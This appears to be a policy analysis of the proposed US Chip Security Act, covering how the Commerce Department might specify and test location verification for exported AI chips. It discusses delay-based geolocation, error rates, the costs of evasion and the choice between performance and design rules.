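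| 210 days | Report to Congress, identifying the mechanisms that the Secretary plans to propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish a proposed rule | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and have the requirement in place | 31 December 2027 |

The text shifts from performance to design with the report at 210 days. Congress has asked for reliable detection, but the Secretary must respond with a list of mechanisms, and the eventual requirement binds only to the extent that it is consistent with that report. Another clause lets the Secretary "require chip security mechanisms that vary by geographical region and by party". The text doesn't mention varying the required reliability instead, for example by setting a stricter target for risky buyers.

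Suppose the report concludes that audits are enough for data centres that American companies run in Ireland, but that chips in Malaysia need pings. The proposed rule might then require every chip exported to Malaysia to answer a timed challenge from an approved landmark once a week. That would be a level 4 rule. To enforce it, BIS would have to specify the message format, the type of signature, which landmarks count and how quickly the chip must reply. If BIS also specified where the chip must keep its key, the rule would reach level 5. The statute would allow the Secretary to impose all of these requirements.

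He could also stay at level 2. For example, the rule could require vendors to detect 95% of staged diversions within 30 days, with no more than one false alarm a year per thousand chips, and accept any method that passed. The executive order's preference for performance objectives would support this. But BIS would need a way to stage diversions and enough trial results to know that the figures were realistic, and it would have seven months before the report was due. Choosing from a list Congress has already written is quicker, so a design rule or a rule permitting a few specified methods looks more likely.

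Money also limits what BIS could do. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the spending needed for the committee's version at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, or about $2 million a year. That might pay for writing a rule and reading reports, but probably not for many inspectors or a large testing programme.

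Vendors would have few ways to resist a badly chosen method. If the Secretary uses all the time allowed for the proposed rule and meets the deadline for the final one, the two are at most 95 days apart. The requirement takes effect by the date the final rule is due, so vendors are guaranteed no time to adapt their products. The amendment also applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review. However, the Secretary must consult industry and outside experts, and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Among other conditions, a waiver would require a finding that existing export-control powers had not dealt with competing foreign chips, and Congress would have to receive a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

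Later changes would depend on a review within two years of enactment, repeated annually for three more years. The reviewers must estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. This is the closest any version comes to defining "reliable". If defeating a check costs more than a smuggler can earn on the chips, the check is probably good enough, whatever its accuracy in kilometres. But the estimate comes after the first rule, and the text does not require the Secretary to set a minimum. If the review finds a better mechanism, the Secretary "may" require it, where the May 2025 bill used "shall".

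### The dispute over prescription

The Semiconductor Industry Association called for a feasibility study in 2025 and came out against the bill in March 2026. It called the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

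That objection fits the May 2025 bill, which required a location mechanism on every exported chip within 180 days. It fits the committee's March 2026 text less well, because the list there includes site audits, which are neither new nor untested. Only the pings clearly match the association's description.

The 2026 texts permit location tracking but let the Secretary choose something else. Supporters and press accounts have nonetheless encouraged the misunderstanding that tracking is required. FDD Action said the March version required chips to have location verification mechanisms before export. On Capitol Releases, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, praised the bill for "implementing location verification". A Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, described a bill that "would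 require chipmakers to track the location" of their processors.

Still, the industry has a stronger argument than the one about untested technology. The Secretary, not the vendor, chooses among audits, company attestations and pings, and a vendor won't know until the 210-day report whether its next generation of chips must answer pings in some countries. For a company planning products years ahead, the Secretary's broad power to prescribe a method may be nearly as worrying as a law that prescribes one.

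Foster has cited Nvidia itself as evidence that location checks are feasible. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had said privately, in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The remark is weak evidence on its own, because Foster is a cosponsor, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Nvidia's later conduct supports him, though. On 30 November, CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the company would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tool for verifying where their chips are. That requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that location checks are infeasible. Because of the word "reliable", the more important question is whether the checks would withstand a determined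 smuggler.

### Where the bill stands

In 2026 the act's sponsors again tried to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed version of that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times) reported that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment.

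Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He first signalled support for the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the measures to the final package. Her unnamed sources said that the three bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that negotiators might release the text within days.

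Until they do, the final wording is uncertain. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the list of alternatives, which includes inventories, seems to have survived. It is unclear from her account whether "reliable verification" still depends on the Secretary's own recommendations, or whether reporting a failed check is mandatory. Both points would affect vendors and verifiers more than the choice between "outfitted" and "secured".

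Both chambers must still pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so failure is unlikely, but lawmakers sometimes remove provisions late in the process. In 2025 a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package. The Korea Times reported in November that the administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

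## Writing and testing a location requirement

If the Chip Security Act becomes law in roughly its June 2026 form, BIS will have to decide how reliable "reliable verification" must be. The simplest performance rule would require vendors to verify each exported chip's location to within a given accuracy. BIS would have to set several figures before anyone could test compliance, and most of them depend on how delay-based location verification works, since Nvidia's own tool uses that method.

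### How a timed reply limits distance

A single check is a timed attestation. The landmark sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. If the signature is valid, the landmark uses that time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

Only the landmark's clock is needed, so, as IAPS points out, the verifier doesn't have to trust a clock inside the chip.

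Let *t* be the time between sending and arrival, *d* the straight-line distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* the highest speed at which the signal could travel, and *p* the time the chip spends on the signature. The signal covers at least *d* in each direction, so

*t* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*

The verifier can't be sure how long the signature took, so the cautious course is to treat *p* as zero. That gives

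*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 100 km. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 150 km.

Congestion and detours add to *t*. IAPS describes a packet that went from Moscow to New York by way of Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Such delays can only make the calculated distance too large. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one shows very little about where it is. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart. A round trip of 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, so the chip could be anywhere on Earth.

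The choice of *v*, the assumed signal speed, can decide whether an honest chip passes. In one of IAPS's examples, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a round trip of about 9.3 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, so the verifier can rule out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit rises to 1,400 km, and the verifier can no longer rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka. The vacuum speed is a firm limit because no signal can exceed it, while a radio or laser link could in principle be faster than fibre. But after a moderate amount of testing with real landmarks, IAPS expects that honest chips would often fail if the verifier used the vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases.

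Computing time can matter even more. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits rather than by a stored key, which someone with physical access might extract. The test program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. If the landmark deducts nothing for this, the bound is 290,000 km. If it deducts the usual running time, a variation of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, still changes the bound by 2,900 km in fibre. An owner who found a way to run the program faster could move the chip further away without increasing the total response time. A rule should therefore state how much computing time the verifier may deduct, and on what evidence.

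### A chip declared in Malaysia

For example, a landmark in Singapore could be used to check a chip that its owner declares to be in Malaysia. If the chip replies in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 km of Singapore at fibre speed and within 450 km at vacuum speed. Either distance rules out China, because Hainan, the nearest part of China likely to hold a data centre, is almost 2,000 km away.

If a verifier in Singapore receives a reply in 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away at fibre speed, a range that includes Hainan and Shenzhen, or up to 4,500 km away at vacuum speed, which also includes Shanghai. The verifier can't tell whether the chip is in one of those places or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. To rule out Hainan, the verifier needs a reply within about 19 milliseconds at fibre speed or 13 at vacuum speed.

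IAPS recommends a hard limit on reply time. If a reply takes longer, the verifier treats the chip as possibly being in a restricted country. O'Gara and colleagues treat slow replies the same way. An owner then gains nothing by deliberately delaying the signal, because the delay makes the chip fail the location check.

The 3-millisecond reply still doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the chip could also be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Batam. BIS also couldn't use 3 milliseconds as the limit for the whole of Malaysia, since a reply from Penang, about 600 km from Singapore, takes at least 6 milliseconds over fibre. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would help, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance implied by each landmark's reply time.

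Repeated attempts also help honest owners. Congestion varies from minute to minute, so the fastest of fifty replies gives a tighter bound on distance than a single reply or the average. Fifty attempts won't help a chip in Hainan pass if no signal can cover the distance in time. BIS could therefore allow many attempts and reduce false alarms without passing more diverted chips, provided that the time limit is based on a speed no signal can exceed.

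### Accuracy in published tests

The bound is usually much larger than the true distance, so researchers have tried to estimate the chip's most likely position instead. The standard baseline is constraint-based geolocation. It first measures signal delays between landmarks to establish how delay relates to distance. It then measures the delay between each landmark and the target, converts each delay into a distance, and finds the area where the resulting circles overlap. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) cites a 2013 version, designed to locate data in the cloud, that had a median error of 166 km.

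Ider and Laurent decided against a general conversion from delay to distance because they found the relationship too variable. Around one landmark, machines with a round-trip delay of about 20 milliseconds were anywhere from 250 to 1,100 km away. Their method, GeoFINDR, compares the target's delays with those of reference machines at known places, picks the closest matches, and calculates a weighted average of their positions. They tested it on one computer south of Paris. They gave the software 24 declared locations, one true and 23 false, and then repeated the test without the landmarks in the Paris area.

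In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used delays between rented AI-chip servers and public landmarks to check whether each server's claimed location was possible. They also tested whether the method would reject eleven decoy locations around the world. The chips included Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre model, and its much older V100.

| Test | Nearest landmark | Result |
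|---|---|---|
| Constraint-based baseline | Not given | Median error 166 km; 90% of errors below 626 km |
| GeoFINDR with Paris landmarks | In the Paris area | Error of 22 km |
| GeoFINDR without Paris landmarks | 135 km away | Error of 304 km with the true declaration; average of 164 km with false ones |
| B200, 168 landmarks | Within 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 decoys |
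| V100, 167 landmarks | Within 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 decoys |
| Rented chip in Sofia, 30 landmarks | Within 3,168 km | Ruled out 9 of 11 decoys but not Reykjavik |

Accuracy depends heavily on how close the landmarks are. When the Paris landmarks were removed, only 4 of GeoFINDR's 24 estimates fell within 50 km of the computer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give "good accuracy globally", but a rule needs a figure for "good", probably a different one for each region. O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in and around restricted countries as an open question, and a test near Paris can't settle it. GeoFINDR's best results may also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Ider and Laurent chose its settings using the same computer they tested it on.

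None of these tests measured accuracy against an owner who was manipulating the signals. The 2013 baseline assumed a cloud provider that moves data only to save money. Ider and Laurent assume a provider with full control of its hardware and access to fast private lines, but they tested only false declarations and left private lines, tunnels and tampering to future work. GeoFINDR also runs on the machine under inspection, so the machine's owner might alter the software.

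Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts. For the B200, the landmarks timed an ordinary reply from the server's network port, not a reply signed by the chip. The timing is good evidence of the port's location, but a verifier can use it to locate the chip only if they know the chip and port are together.

Nvidia has published even less information that BIS could test. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the company's software could indicate the country in which a chip operates. The American Bazaar, relaying a Reuters report, quotes an Nvidia official comparing the software's accuracy to that of other internet-based services. Neither article gives an error rate. Avellar and Grunewald call a separate prototype for H100 chips rudimentary and also give no accuracy figure.

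### Kilometres and borders

American rules on locating emergency calls set limits in metres, and BIS could similarly require, for example, that 95% of reported chip locations be within 100 km of the true location. But an export licence depends on which country a chip is in, so the same error matters more in some places than in others. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a method that met the target could still place a chip in the wrong country. For a chip in Perth, Australia, even an error of 1,000 km would not place it in a restricted country.

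IAPS suggests a test that takes account of this. A landmark covers a place if the maximum possible distance to the chip is less than the distance to the nearest restricted territory. If *r* is the distance from the landmark to that territory, the chip passes when

*v* × *t* / 2 < *r*

For a landmark in Gdansk, *r* is about 100 km, so at fibre speed the chip must reply within 1 millisecond. For a landmark in Singapore, the limit is about 19 milliseconds. The required accuracy therefore depends on local geography, and BIS doesn't have to pick one distance for the whole world.

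BIS would still have to define "restricted territory". Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, China, but only about 50 km from North Korea, which is also under an American arms embargo. If the rule included North Korea, a landmark in Seoul would have to receive a reply within half a millisecond. IAPS considers it implausible that a chip that replies quickly is in North Korea, because the country is so poorly connected to the internet. BIS might reasonably leave North Korea out of the timing test for that reason, but it would have to do so explicitly. If the Secretary named Thailand a destination of concern, some chips in northern Malaysia could start failing the test even though they had not moved and were replying as quickly as before.

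This test can only rule places out. It can't show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than Singapore, because Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city with many data centres, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. Under the June text, that gap would matter only if the Secretary named Singapore a destination of concern. A licence condition that confined chips to Malaysia would need other evidence, such as an inspection.

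An accuracy requirement should apply separately to each country or group of sites. If BIS required 95% accuracy across all of a vendor's chips, a vendor that was accurate in Western Europe could meet the requirement while being wrong about every chip near the Chinese border, as long as those chips made up less than 5% of the total.

### The other terms of the rule

The table below shows what a complete requirement might contain. The values are illustrative, and BIS would need trials before adopting any of them.

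| Term | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Question for the check | Is the chip outside every destination of concern? |
| Missed diversions | At most 5% of staged diversions undetected after 30 days |
| False alarms | At most one a year per thousand correctly placed chips |
| Assumed signal speed | Light in a vacuum, with nothing deducted for computing |
| Frequency | Weekly, at times that the verifier chooses |
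| Coverage | 99% of exported chips in each country |
| Transit and storage | First reply within 60 days of export |
| Silence | A report after 14 days without a reply |
| Attacker | An owner who controls the building and its network but wants to avoid discovery |

Some of these terms conflict. If assuming the vacuum speed causes half of all honest chips to fail the test, as IAPS fears, no vendor could keep false alarms to one per thousand without many more landmarks, and perhaps not even then. BIS could assume fibre speed and accept a small risk from faster links, or keep the vacuum speed and tolerate more false alarms. If the rule sets only an accuracy figure, each vendor will make that choice for itself.

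The timing of a check matters as well as its frequency. Avellar and Grunewald envisage BIS periodically asking exporters or end users to start a check with the nearest landmark. If the owner can choose the hour, it may have time to prepare. A rule can prevent this by requiring the verifier to send the challenge without notice.

Coverage of 99% would leave 1,000 chips unchecked in a population of 100,000. If smugglers know which chips those are, they will prefer them. The unchecked chips are unlikely to be random, because they would include older chips without suitable keys and chips in data centres that their owners keep off the internet for security. O'Gara and colleagues list such isolated sites as an unsolved problem, along with scaling the checks to millions of chips. BIS could require regular inspections of any chip that can't reply.

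A chip in a crate or warehouse can't reply either, so the rule needs a deadline for the first reply. After that, the main difficulty is telling a diverted chip from a broken one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-centre chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 450 of every 100,000 chips would permanently stop replying each year because of ordinary failures. Owners would need a way to prove that a chip had failed, perhaps by returning it, or smugglers could report stolen chips as broken.

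IAPS borrows a three-level scale to classify attackers. Minimally adversarial owners spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial owners will spend a good deal but still want to avoid discovery. Openly adversarial owners, such as hostile states, don't mind being discovered. IAPS places export-control enforcement against large international companies at the covert level, so that level is a sensible starting point for BIS. A method that passes at that level might still fail against a government.

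### When most chips are honest

Even small error rates can produce many false alarms, because most chips are where they should be. Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips, of which 1% are diverted. If the check misses 1% of diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 990 diverted chips and about 990 that are where they should be.

- Of the 1,000 diverted chips, it flags 990 and misses 10.
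- Of the 99,000 other chips, it wrongly flags 990.

Half of the 1,980 alarms are therefore false, although the check is right about 99% of chips. In general, if *b* is the share of chips diverted, *m* the rate of missed diversions and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of alarms that are true is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

About 9% of alarms would be true if 0.1% of the chips were diverted, compared with about 92% if 10% were. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence of diversion at a suspicious reseller than across a vendor's whole customer list, which is a reason to set different follow-up procedures for different buyers.

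These figures are for one round. If the false alarms were independent each week, weekly checks would produce more than 51,000 of them in a year. To keep to one false alarm a year per thousand chips, a weekly check could wrongly flag only about one chip in 52,000. A limit of "1% false alarms" allows a very wide range of false alarm rates unless the rule specifies whether the limit applies per check or per year.

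In practice, false alarms would not be independent, because chips in one data centre share a connection and a slow line could flag hundreds of them together, week after week. A second check would then do little to clear them, but one visit might clear them all. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar sequence, using timed replies for initial detection, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's bill would cost about $2 million a year, or roughly $1,000 for each of the 1,980 alarms if BIS spent it all on follow-up.

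*Securing Internet geolocation* (2018), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, covers two methods of checking a claimed location and lists false rejections as a subject for further research. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues were still asking how to minimise false positives that could disrupt chip users' work.

### Tests with and without an opponent

A few months of trials with chips at known sites would show how network congestion, indirect routing and equipment failures affect the results, but not how the method performs against an owner who wants a false result. Network faults occur more or less by chance, so a large trial gives a fair estimate of how often they will mislead the verifier. An attacker looks for the unusual conditions in which the check fails and recreates them, so a method that was wrong 0.1% of the time in the trial could be wrong every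 time against someone who has found its weakness.

According to *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which presents a location protocol designed to tolerate dishonest participants, traditional methods concentrate on reducing measurement noise and are "very vulnerable" to people who deliberately depart from the procedure. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that an attacker who can both lengthen and shorten the measured delays can forge a location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen target, which is about as precise as GeoFINDR at its best. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays alone could move the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

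An owner can attack a timed check by slowing replies down or speeding them up, interfering with a landmark, or having another machine answer with the chip's key. Delay does not harm a verifier who uses only the bound and a hard limit, because it makes the chip fail the check. But it can seriously mislead a method that estimates position, because such a method infers distance from delay.

A narrow accuracy target could therefore encourage the wrong design. If BIS asks for location within 100 km and tests only chips whose operators aren't trying to fake their location, a position estimate will usually score better than a bound, even though it is easier to fake. If BIS asks whether a chip could be in a restricted country, the bound is the natural choice. Vendors could choose either method in both cases, but the test would influence which one they chose.

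BIS could also hire a team to attack the system. The team would get sample chips, a budget and a deadline, and try to make a chip in one place appear to be in another. This would be a much better test of a rule aimed at smugglers. Tee and Happel expect their own method to need several rounds of such attacks and repairs before anyone could rely on it. But if a team fails, this shows only that it could not defeat the method with that budget in that time.

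### Cost of defeat as a measure

The review required by the June amendment would estimate what it costs to defeat each mechanism on a large scale. That cost is closer to the law's purpose than a distance standard is. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some people can still evade it. An accurate mechanism can still be cheap to defeat. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres, but IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake its signals for about $200.

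The cost has to be a cost per chip. If defeating a check takes a fixed outlay *F* plus a further cost *c* for each of *N* chips, evasion pays when the gain per chip is greater than

*c* + *F*/*N*

The fixed cost per chip falls as *N* grows. IAPS roughly estimates that leasing a private fibre line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk, one way to shorten delays, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Over a year, ignoring all other costs, that is $9,360 to $140,400 per chip for ten chips, but only $94 to $1,404 per chip for a thousand, which is small compared with the price of an H100. Defeating a check that deterred a small smuggler might therefore be a minor expense for a large one, and Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. BIS would have to state the number of chips along with the minimum cost.

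A private line can't carry a signal faster than light travels in fibre, so it can't defeat a limit based on that speed. It helps an attacker when the verifier has calibrated the check to ordinary internet traffic, or has relaxed the limit so that fewer compliant chips fail. Reducing false alarms this way may therefore make the check cheaper to defeat, so BIS would have to set the false-alarm rate and the cost of defeat together.

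The weakness of this measure is that nobody can observe the true cost of defeat, which is the cost of the cheapest attack anyone could find. A successful attack puts an upper limit on that cost, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because another team might know a cheaper way. The cost can also drop suddenly if someone publishes a tool that others can copy. And it matters little to a government that wants the chips for military use and doesn't need to make a profit.

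BIS could still use the cost of defeat to reject methods, refusing any that an independent team defeats for less than a stated sum per chip, at a stated number of chips. It could also withdraw approval if a cheaper attack appears later. Error rates from honest trials would remain a separate requirement. If BIS wanted the results of the attacks before it wrote the first rule, it would need to commission them itself rather than wait for the amendment's review.

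## The case for leaving the mechanism to vendors

BIS could publish its error rates and a minimum cost of defeat and stop there, leaving Nvidia and AMD to work out how to meet them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Vendors know their own hardware better than BIS does.
2. Nobody yet knows the best way to verify where a chip is.
3. If a rule names a method, the industry will be stuck with it after better ones appear.
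4. A method that is cheap for one vendor may be expensive for another.

If all four are true, a performance rule should reach the same result as a design rule at lower cost, and the result should improve as vendors invent better methods. For location verification, the cost saving is probably the weakest part of this argument.

### What vendors know

Tee and Happel had limited knowledge of the chips' design when they developed their method for fingerprinting GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell) in May 2026. Their program makes a chip's processing blocks (132 in Nvidia's H200) race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that changes the delays in the race, and each seed produces a different fingerprint. Nvidia keeps much of its chips' design secret,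 so Tee and Happel refined the program by trial and error. They write that proprietary knowledge would greatly help anyone testing its security.

Someone must also record each chip's fingerprints before the sale, while the vendor still has the chip. Every check needs a fresh seed, so weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, and 2.9 seconds per run, recording takes about 100 minutes per chip. Nvidia can judge much better than BIS whether its production line can spare that time.

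Vendors have also built location tools without a mandate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report in which two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News. That is around 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Neither example is much evidence about smugglers, though. Alphabet owns the buildings it monitors, and Nvidia did not announce that it would make its tool compulsory for some customers until Congress was close to acting.

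A vendor that knows its hardware may also have little desire to find diverted chips. In October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A company that believes this has little reason to put its best engineers on the problem. A performance-based rule could give it one, but only if the test is hard to pass.

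### How much is known about the best method

Several studies favour timing a chip's reply. IAPS judged delay-based schemes the most promising in its early comparison of methods. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that timed pings and physical inspections were the two best options, with pings more cost-effective. It recommended pings supplemented by a few inspections.

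Avellar and Grunewald compared ten methods they thought BIS, exporters or auditors could implement within about a year. Six check where chips are, two check who buys them and two check how the buyers use them.

| Method | In use already? | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | High |
| Random request to return a chip | No | High | Moderate |
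| Delay-based location verification | No | High | Low |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | In similar form | Medium | Moderate, during setup |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | In similar form | Medium | Moderate |
| Enhanced checks on customers | Yes | Medium | Low |
| Audits of those customer checks | In similar form | Medium | Low |
| Audits of computing power sold by cloud companies | No | Medium | Moderate |
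| Tracing chips through export documents | In similar form | Low | Low |
| Comparing a buyer's declared use with its business | In similar form | Low | Low |

Only delay-based verification needs a function in the chip. A random return request, which needs no such function, gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If the chip is already in China, the owner will struggle to meet the deadline. BIS could run such a scheme without help from Nvidia's designers, so the vendor's knowledge of its hardware matters less under a rule that accepts every kind of evidence.

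The ratings are the judgement of Avellar and Grunewald, who ran no tests, and the high ones look generous. They define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers linked to a state, but they also explain that an owner could shorten delays by using private fibre, or could take over a landmark. They describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

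Two of the three studies also have ties to the same institution, because Grunewald works at IAPS, which first published the comparison of ten methods. Only CSET is separate. Their agreement still weakens the claim that nobody knows which general approach to use, and BIS would have reasonable grounds for choosing timed replies today.

A regulator would have much weaker grounds for specifying how the chip must prove its identity when it replies. The chip would usually do this with a stored key. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design the relevant security system to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that an attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope.

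A test of fingerprinting, which needs no key, covered 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in all. When fingerprints from some runs were compared with those recorded in others, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval, 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs identified every chip correctly.

Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a million. Every chip tested was also on the register, whereas a real verifier must reject unregistered chips that resemble registered ones. Tee and Happel did not establish whether fingerprints stay the same after shipping, over years of use or at different temperatures. Nor did they test whether an attacker could imitate a chip with software.

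In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tried a different measurement on five rented GPUs. Their program measures how long each processing block takes to read from different parts of the chip's memory, and saves the results with network timings in a small file called a topology certificate. Any verifier can check the file without owning a GPU or trusting a vendor's key. They repeated the measurement on an RTX 5090 for six hours under full load, and it typically varied by only 0.09 of a clock cycle.

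The certificate also reveals a chip's model, so a dealer who passed off Nvidia's old V100 as the newer B200 would be easy to catch. The V100's memory system is undivided, the H200's is split in two, and the B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, with a delay of 30 clock cycles for crossing between them.

But the identity test compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with 170 and 188 processing blocks. The program told them apart every time. A smuggler would replace an H200 with another H200, and for that case Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others. The certificate also can't prove that the firmware is unaltered, and Alpay and Alpay regard the vendor's own attestation as stronger wherever a chip offers it.

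Neither method is ready for a mandate, but either might eventually replace or supplement the stored key. Vendors could adopt them under a level 4 rule that required a timed reply without specifying how to prove identity, but not under a level 5 rule that required a signature from a key in a named module.

### What the freedom to choose would save

Citing earlier IAPS work, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of delay-based verification at under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer reports that the annual figure is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. It adds that the real cost might be lower, because a demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google's cloud.

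A network that costs $12.5 million a year would cost a vendor with a million exported chips $12.50 per chip annually, which is trivial beside the $34,000 price of an H100. A vendor with only 50,000 chips abroad would pay $250 per chip for the same network. Costs per chip therefore differ between vendors mostly because of scale, and a shared network would remove much of the difference.

The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating alarms, securing the landmarks and losing customers who distrust the feature. Lost sales could easily be the largest of these costs. Vendors would face that risk under either kind of rule, but under a performance rule they could at least look for a method their customers found acceptable.

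Economists often reason that a performance rule can't cost more than a design rule with the same target, because the vendor may always choose the method that the design rule would have named. This overlooks the cost of proving that a method works. Let *C* be the cost of building and running the named method and *A* the cost of proving compliance with it, and let *C*′ and *A*′ be the same costs for an alternative. Freedom saves money only if

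*C* − *C*′ > *A*′ − *A*

Under a design rule, *A* is small because an inspector only checks that the protocol is there. Under a performance rule, *A*′ includes trials in many countries and perhaps a hired team of attackers. The left side can't be greater than *C*, because even a free alternative would save only *C* on the mechanism. If the named method is a timed reply, *C* is at most about $13.5 million in the first year on IAPS's figures, and the trials could cost a good part of that.

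A vendor could lose far more than $13.5 million if a design rule forced it to redesign its chips around a named module. According to Transformer, major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, whereas IAPS thought vendors might introduce location verification in as little as six months. The shorter estimate depends on the chip already containing a suitable key, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's own documents show that it does. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against level 5 rules than against level 4 rules.

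### Whether vendors would keep improving

A named method lasts longest when Congress writes it into a statute. BIS can amend its own rules faster, as it showed in November 2026. Under a performance rule, a vendor could use a better method in its next product without asking BIS to amend anything. The rule would do little for chips already sold, because BIS can't change their hardware, whether the government or the vendor chose the method.

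Vendors also need a reason to look for better methods. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) used patents to study scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. Before the 1990 law, new American plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide. Under that rule, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide. The 1990 law introduced tradable pollution permits, which made every extra ton removed worth money, and later inventions improved removal.

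A location rule with a fixed target could have the same effect as the old scrubber rule. If BIS allowed vendors to miss 5% of staged diversions, they would look for cheaper ways to meet that limit and would gain nothing by missing only 1%. The promise that a performance rule "improves over time" would then mainly mean that compliance gets cheaper. To encourage better detection, BIS could tighten the limit every few years, or inspect a vendor's customers less often if the vendor's method did better than required.

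Design rules also do better in one theoretical case. David Besanko's *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution* (1987) modelled an industry with only a few sellers and found that neither kind of rule is always better. Companies in such an industry already sell less than would be best for society because doing so keeps prices high. A cap on each company's emissions may reduce output further, because selling less is one way to comply with a cap but not with an order to install a device.

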